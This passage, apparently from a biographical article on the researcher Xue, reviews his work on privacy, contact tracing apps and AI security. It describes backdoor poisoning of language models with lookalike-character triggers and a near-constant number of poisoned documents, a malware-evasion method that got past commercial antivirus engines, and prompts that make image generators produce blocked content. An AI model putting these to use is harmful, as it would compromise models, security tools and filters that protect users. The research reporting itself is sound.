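Li and colleagues did not test any defences. They acknowledged that a spelling checker could easily remove the lookalike characters. They also proposed feeding a model a batch of text containing likely triggers and counting the unexpected outputs, but this works only if the defender knows what kind of trigger to look for.

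These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models were from the generation of BERT and GPT-2 and tiny by current standards. Poisoning is still a danger for larger models, however. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of them, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

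The planted behaviour was only gibberish output, which is less useful to an attacker than a false translation. Still, the finding suggests that the percentages in Xue's papers are a poor guide to the risk for larger models. If the number of documents needed hardly grows with model size, an attacker needs an ever smaller share of the training data.

### Voice assistants and contact tracing apps

Xue continued to study privacy during these years. *The Audio Auditor* (Miao, Xue and colleagues, 2021) applied membership inference, an attack on machine learning, to voice services so that people without access to a company's speech recognition model could find out whether the company had trained it on their speech.

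The auditor submits recordings of a person's voice and examines the transcripts. A model tends to transcribe the voices it was trained on a little differently, and the auditor is trained to detect the difference. It looks for signs that the model was trained on any recordings of the person, so it does not need the exact ones the company used. In a trial on Apple's Siri, it was right more than 80% of the time, which is enough to raise a suspicion but would be weak proof in an individual complaint.

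During the COVID-19 pandemic, Xue worked on a subject closer to his early research on phones and location. Contact tracing apps use Bluetooth to record which phones have been near each other, so that health authorities can warn people who may have caught the virus. In *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* (2021), Sun, Wang and colleagues, with Xue as third author, built COVIDGuardian, a tool that searches such apps for security flaws and leaks of personal data. They ran it on apps from around the world, reported problems to the developers, and surveyed users about their concerns.

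Australia's app, COVIDSafe, did well in the comparison. Press headlines from July 2020, listed in the University of Adelaide profile, called it "best of class for privacy" and the "safest in the world". The second claim is stronger than this kind of comparison can support. Scanning an app's code can find known types of weakness, but it cannot show that the app is safe in every respect or that it helps to control a disease.

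Critics objected on both points. Jim Mussared, a software developer, showed soon after the launch in April 2020 that the app gave away enough information over Bluetooth for someone nearby to recognise the same phone again. Others criticised the government for storing the data centrally, and said the app often failed to register contacts between locked iPhones. When the health minister, Mark Butler, shut the app down in August 2022, he said it had cost more than A$21 million and found only two positive cases that human contact tracers had missed. These figures do not contradict the study, which compared security and privacy, but they do show that the favourable headlines were little evidence of the app's value.

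In 2020, Xue, Ruoxi Sun and others also presented a design for VenueTrace, an alternative contact tracing system with privacy as a central aim.

### Collaborators in China and Australia

After his PhD, Xue's most important link to China was Haojin Zhu. The Adelaide profile lists 15 papers they wrote together between 2016 and 2022. Many covered subjects other than attacks on machine learning, such as advertising fraud, manipulated search results and network services in iPhone apps. Xue's doctoral supervisor, Keith Ross, joined them for a 2018 study of fake reviewers. Shaofeng Li, the first author of both backdoor papers, gave Adelaide as a second affiliation on the one about images.

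At Macquarie, Xue worked with Dali Kaafar, who led the university's cyber security hub and co-wrote the Audio Auditor paper. Its first author was Yuantian Miao. Benjamin Zi Hao Zhao, of the University of New South Wales and Data61, worked on that paper and both backdoor studies. He also researched poisoning attacks on simpler statistical models with Xue, Jialin Wen and Haifeng Qian, Xue's collaborator from East China Normal.

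Ruoxi Sun was Xue's most frequent co-author from the Adelaide years, with eight papers on the profile's list. Wei Wang, Damith Ranasinghe, Gareth Tyson and Seyit Camtepe worked with them on the contact tracing study. Camtepe is now Xue's team leader at CSIRO. The profile does not identify which co-authors were students, but Hamish Spencer evidently was, as first author of the malware paper that won a student prize in 2022. Matthew Crawford led another paper at the same conference, on detecting malware altered to avoid detection. Xue continued to study this problem at Data61.

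## AI security at Data61, 2022 to 2026

### Colleagues and funding

According to CSIRO's October 2025 page for the CySA team, Xue's AI Security group is one of two sub-teams under Seyit Camtepe. The group works on making AI trustworthy and on guardrails for designing and using it. Muhammad Ejaz Ahmed leads the other sub-team, Automated Security, which uses AI to analyse malware and find weaknesses in software.

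Camtepe's team belongs to a larger group, led by Surya Nepal, with more than 50 research staff and more than 50 research students. In November 2025, CSIRO's staff directory, *Our Staff*, listed Ruoxi Sun, Xue's most frequent co-author at Adelaide, as a PhD candidate there. That entry is probably out of date, since Xue's entry lists committees from 2022 and 2023 as current. Sun had already given Data61 as a second affiliation on a malware study with Xue and Nepal.

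Xue's closest collaborator at Data61 is Derui (Derek) Wang, who took a joint doctorate there and at Swinburne University. CSIRO's page *Dr Derek Wang* lists nine papers they wrote together from 2023 to 2025. *StyleFool* and *LogoStyleFool* present evasion attacks that change a video's visual style so that a model misclassifies it. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* is about detecting backdoors, whereas Xue's work at Adelaide had been on planting them. *CAMP in the Odyssey* provides certified guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A certified guarantee is a bound proved to hold for every case within stated conditions, rather than one observed only in tests.

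Wang also leads the AI security work in two projects of the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, which the Australian government partly funds. One is about AI agents for "blue teams", the people who defend computer networks, and the other is about controlling what AI can learn from data, the subject of Wang and Xue's best-known paper. Xue's work on that paper also had funding from an Australian Research Council grant, evidently the one for privacy compliance in apps, and from the joint program of CSIRO and the US National Science Foundation.

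### Malware that gets past commercial detectors

In their 2017 poisoning study, Xue and his co-authors altered lists of features and left rebuilding working malware for later. Sun, Wang and colleagues did that rebuilding in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (2021). The paper is a preprint of *Mate! Are You Really Aware?*, which won an award at FSE in 2023. Wang is Wei Wang of the University of Adelaide.

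Their attacker fully understands one machine learning detector and uses it to prepare malware for other detectors. SHAP, a standard technique, estimates how far each feature of an app pushes the detector towards "malicious" or "harmless". The researchers scored each feature by multiplying the range of its estimates by the number of apps in which it pointed towards "malicious". The features with the highest scores were the most worth changing.

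Software then rebuilt the app with the changes. For example, it could add function calls typical of harmless apps under a condition that is never true, such as a time below zero. The phone never runs the added code, so the malware still works.

The attack reduced the detection rates of four machine learning detectors by 91.75% on average. The altered apps also got past an average of 36.69 of 60 commercial antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal. This count may include engines that would have missed the original malware, as 28 of 67 did in the paper's opening example. An attack built on one detector worked on another to the extent that both relied on the same features. Sun and colleagues did not name the antivirus products and withheld their attack tool from general release.

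### Images that resist training

Xue's most prominent work at Data61 is a defence meant to limit how much a model can learn from protected images. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to prove such a limit in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, which appeared at NDSS in 2025.

An unlearnable example is data altered slightly so that models trained on it perform poorly on clean data. In this paper, every image in a class gets the same faint pattern, so all the cats share one pattern and all the trucks another. A network trained on these images learns the patterns because they are easier to recognise than cats and trucks. It does well in training but fails on ordinary photographs, which lack the added patterns.

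Earlier researchers had judged this kind of protection by training a few models and measuring how badly they performed, which left open whether someone else's model would do better. Wang and colleagues showed that one could do much better, using what they called a recovery attack. They took a network trained on images protected by an existing method, error-minimising noise, and trained it further on 5% to 10% of the original images. Although they allowed only small changes to its parameters, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 10%, no better than guessing, to nearly 80%.

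### What the guarantee covers and how to compute it

Their alternative measure, (q, η)-learnability, is a ceiling on accuracy. The data owner first trains a reference model, the surrogate, on the protected images. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the surrogate's weights gives a distribution of models centred on the surrogate. That centre may also shift by a distance of up to η. For each of the resulting distributions, a model drawn at random has a probability of at least q of scoring at or below the ceiling on clean test images.

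There are infinitely many such clouds, but the proof makes it enough to examine the one centred on the surrogate. Clouds whose centres are close together overlap heavily, so a small move can change the share of accurate models only by a limited amount. To allow for every permitted move, one reads the accuracies in the original cloud at a stricter percentile:

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a percentile. The proof adapts randomised smoothing, which researchers had mostly used to show that small changes to an image would not change a model's answer. Wang and colleagues added the random noise to the model's weights instead of to the image.

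The computation has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the protected images.
2. Make 1,000 copies of it and add random noise to the weights of each.
3. Test every copy on clean images and rank the copies by accuracy.
4. Find the copy at percentile q̄, then move up the ranking to allow for chance in the sample. The accuracy at that place is the ceiling. If the ranking has no suitable place left, the method gives no answer.

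One ceiling in the paper is 13.43%, for CIFAR-10 with q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1. The 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. Adding η/σ, which is 1.25, gives 2.53, or about the 99.4th percentile. When the 1,000 copies are ranked from least to most accurate, that corresponds to the 995th. The allowance for chance, at 99% confidence, moves it to the 999th, so the ceiling is the second-best accuracy among the copies.

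A model drawn at random from any cloud of that width, centred within a distance of 1 from the surrogate, has at least a 90% chance of classifying at most 13.43% of the test images correctly. Guessing would get 10% right, and a network trained on unprotected images gets about 95%. The 13.43% limit applies to one particular set of test images. To extend it to new images of the same kind, the owner has to add a margin, which is about five percentage points for a test set of 5,000, according to the paper.

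Enough noise will ruin any network, whatever its training data, so a low ceiling might reflect the noise rather than the protection. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the surrogate with noise on its weights, which made it more tolerant of noise. But they trained it with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the example above uses 0.8. They acknowledged that large noise makes the ceiling less informative. With less noise, however, the method covers a smaller distance, and at σ = 0.25 it produced no result beyond η = 0.3.

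The researchers also used noisy weights when designing the patterns so that the patterns would mislead many nearby models as well as the surrogate. They called the results provably unlearnable examples, or PUEs. One training run for the patterns and the surrogate took about 40 hours on a single graphics processor.

It is less clear that PUEs have a lower ceiling than older methods. For the same settings, the paper gives 14.33% for error-minimising noise and 13.65% for one-pixel shortcuts, which alter a single pixel in each image. But Wang and colleagues adjusted both figures as if all the surrogates had started with the same accuracy, to compare how much accuracy the noise could restore. Without the adjustment, the ceilings are 13.39% and 13.93%, so the one for error-minimising noise is very slightly lower than the one for PUEs.

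### Models outside the guarantee

The guarantee applies only to models in what the paper calls the certified parameter set, meaning models drawn from the permitted clouds. An unauthorised user would train a model rather than draw one at random from a cloud, so Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on protected CIFAR-10 images to see whether the set would include such models. Corresponding weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across the networks, far less than the noise. They concluded that the set can cover models from standard training.

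This does not follow. Each network has about 11 million weights, and small differences add up. Noise of 0.25 on every weight almost always moves a model a total distance of around 830 from the centre of its cloud, whereas the ten trained networks were only about 33 apart. A trained network is therefore nothing like a typical random draw and could easily be among the 10% of cases that the guarantee leaves out.

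The recovery attacks suggest that this matters in practice. An attacker with 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images could raise the surrogate's accuracy only from 10.68% to 12.98%. But the same attack on an ordinary network trained on PUEs raised its accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37%. This is poor protection, though slightly better than that of error-minimising noise, where accuracy recovered to 78.55%.

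The training method also affects how well the protection works. The next table shows the accuracy of networks trained on protected CIFAR-10 images and tested on clean ones, so lower figures mean better protection. The middle three methods vary the training images, for instance by covering part of each or blending two together. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small deliberate changes to its input.

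| Training method | PUEs | Error-minimising noise | One-pixel shortcuts | Unprotected images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10.62% | 11.89% | 12.95% | 94.90% |
| CutOut | 12.05% | 14.42% | 57.69% | 95.18% |
| MixUp | 24.66% | 17.79% | 32.99% | 95.21% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 35.33% | 22.71% | 65.61% | 95.14% |
| Adversarial training | 85.03% | 85.06% | 10.45% | 84.97% |

PUEs worked very well against ordinary training, including on a 100-class selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where accuracy fell from 79.86% to 4.56%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, both older methods protected slightly better. Adversarial training removed the protection completely, and two of the other methods raised accuracy well above 13.43%. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the networks fall outside its conditions, but an unauthorised user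 can choose any of these methods.

### CSIRO's public claims

The press release made a stronger claim than the paper. CSIRO (2025) announced in August that the mathematical guarantee holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts". But adversarial training, a form of retraining, defeated the method in the researchers' own tests. Wang and colleagues say on their project website that the guarantee applies as long as the models "fall within a certified parameter set". The release omitted this condition, though it did describe the method as "still theoretical", with results from a controlled laboratory setting.

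CSIRO also suggested that people could protect their photos before posting them, to stop AI systems from learning their faces for deepfakes. The experiments do not support this yet, because they tested models that classify images, and deepfakes come from models that generate them. The method also needs a high proportion of protected data. Wang and colleagues described this as an advantage, since a few protected images in a clean dataset would not hinder authorised users. But it also means that one person's protected photos would do little in a large collection of unprotected ones. Wang's other suggestion, that a platform could protect every image its users upload, fits the method better.

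CSIRO said it planned to extend the technique to text, music and video. The paper includes a small trial on text, which used an existing method for making sentences unlearnable. The ceiling on accuracy was 61% in a task with two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time.

### Later criticism and a rival method

Many developers adapt a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that this greatly weakens unlearnable examples, because such a network already recognises real objects and relies less on the patterns. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, a pretrained network reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 84.10% on unprotected images. The six methods they tested did not include PUEs, which may well share the weakness because they build on error-minimising noise. Their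 own method, BAIT, links the patterns to wrong labels and held the same network to 14.40%, though without a proved limit on accuracy.

A group at Singapore Management University tried a different kind of proof. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If some images could equally well be cats or dogs, even a perfect classifier will get some wrong. Their method alters images so the classes overlap more, which raises an estimate of this error. The AAAI conference published the paper in March 2026.

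Its main advantage is with mixed data. A network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised accuracy to 92.51%, so the "protected" images still helped training. Adding it with the new alterations lowered accuracy to 69.68%. When all the images were protected, accuracy was 28.12%, much higher than Wang and Xue's 10.62% for ordinary training. Under adversarial training, accuracy was 74.5%, so the protection was still weak.

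The proof is also weaker than the title suggests. It shows that the estimated Bayes error will not fall, but not how much it must rise. It concerns the altered images, whereas the owner wants to limit accuracy on clean ones, so it provides no ceiling of the kind Wang and Xue calculated. Zhang and colleagues wrote that existing methods lack formal guarantees, but they neither cited nor tested PUEs. A direct comparison would be useful because each method has been strongest where the other is weak or untested.

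### Forgetting data and limiting its use

Unlearnable examples are meant to stop a model from learning in the first place, whereas *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2025), by Dayong Ye, Xue and six others, concerns machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The data is usually a set of individual records, but a reinforcement learning program learns by acting in an environment, as a cleaning robot might learn the layout of a house. The owner may later want the robot to forget the whole house. It is difficult to remove that knowledge without making the program perform worse in other environments, and to check that the knowledge is gone.

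At USENIX Security in 2024, Xue and his co-authors presented work on purpose limitation, the privacy law principle that an organisation should use personal data only for the purposes for which it collected them. The principle is relevant to machine learning because a company can easily reuse data from one service to train a model for another. *Modifier Unlocked* (2025), which Xue co-authored, is about prompts that get image generators to produce content they are supposed to block.

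### Public statements on AI

Xue seems to have said very little in public about AI risk, AI safety or regulation outside his research papers. CSIRO's release on unlearnable examples quotes only Wang. Xue was a guest editor of the *IEEE Security & Privacy* issue on trustworthy AI. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, which he wrote with four others, opens by citing European and American rules on privacy and AI as reasons for the research. None of this shows whether Xue favours stricter regulation, or how serious he thinks the risks of advanced AI are.
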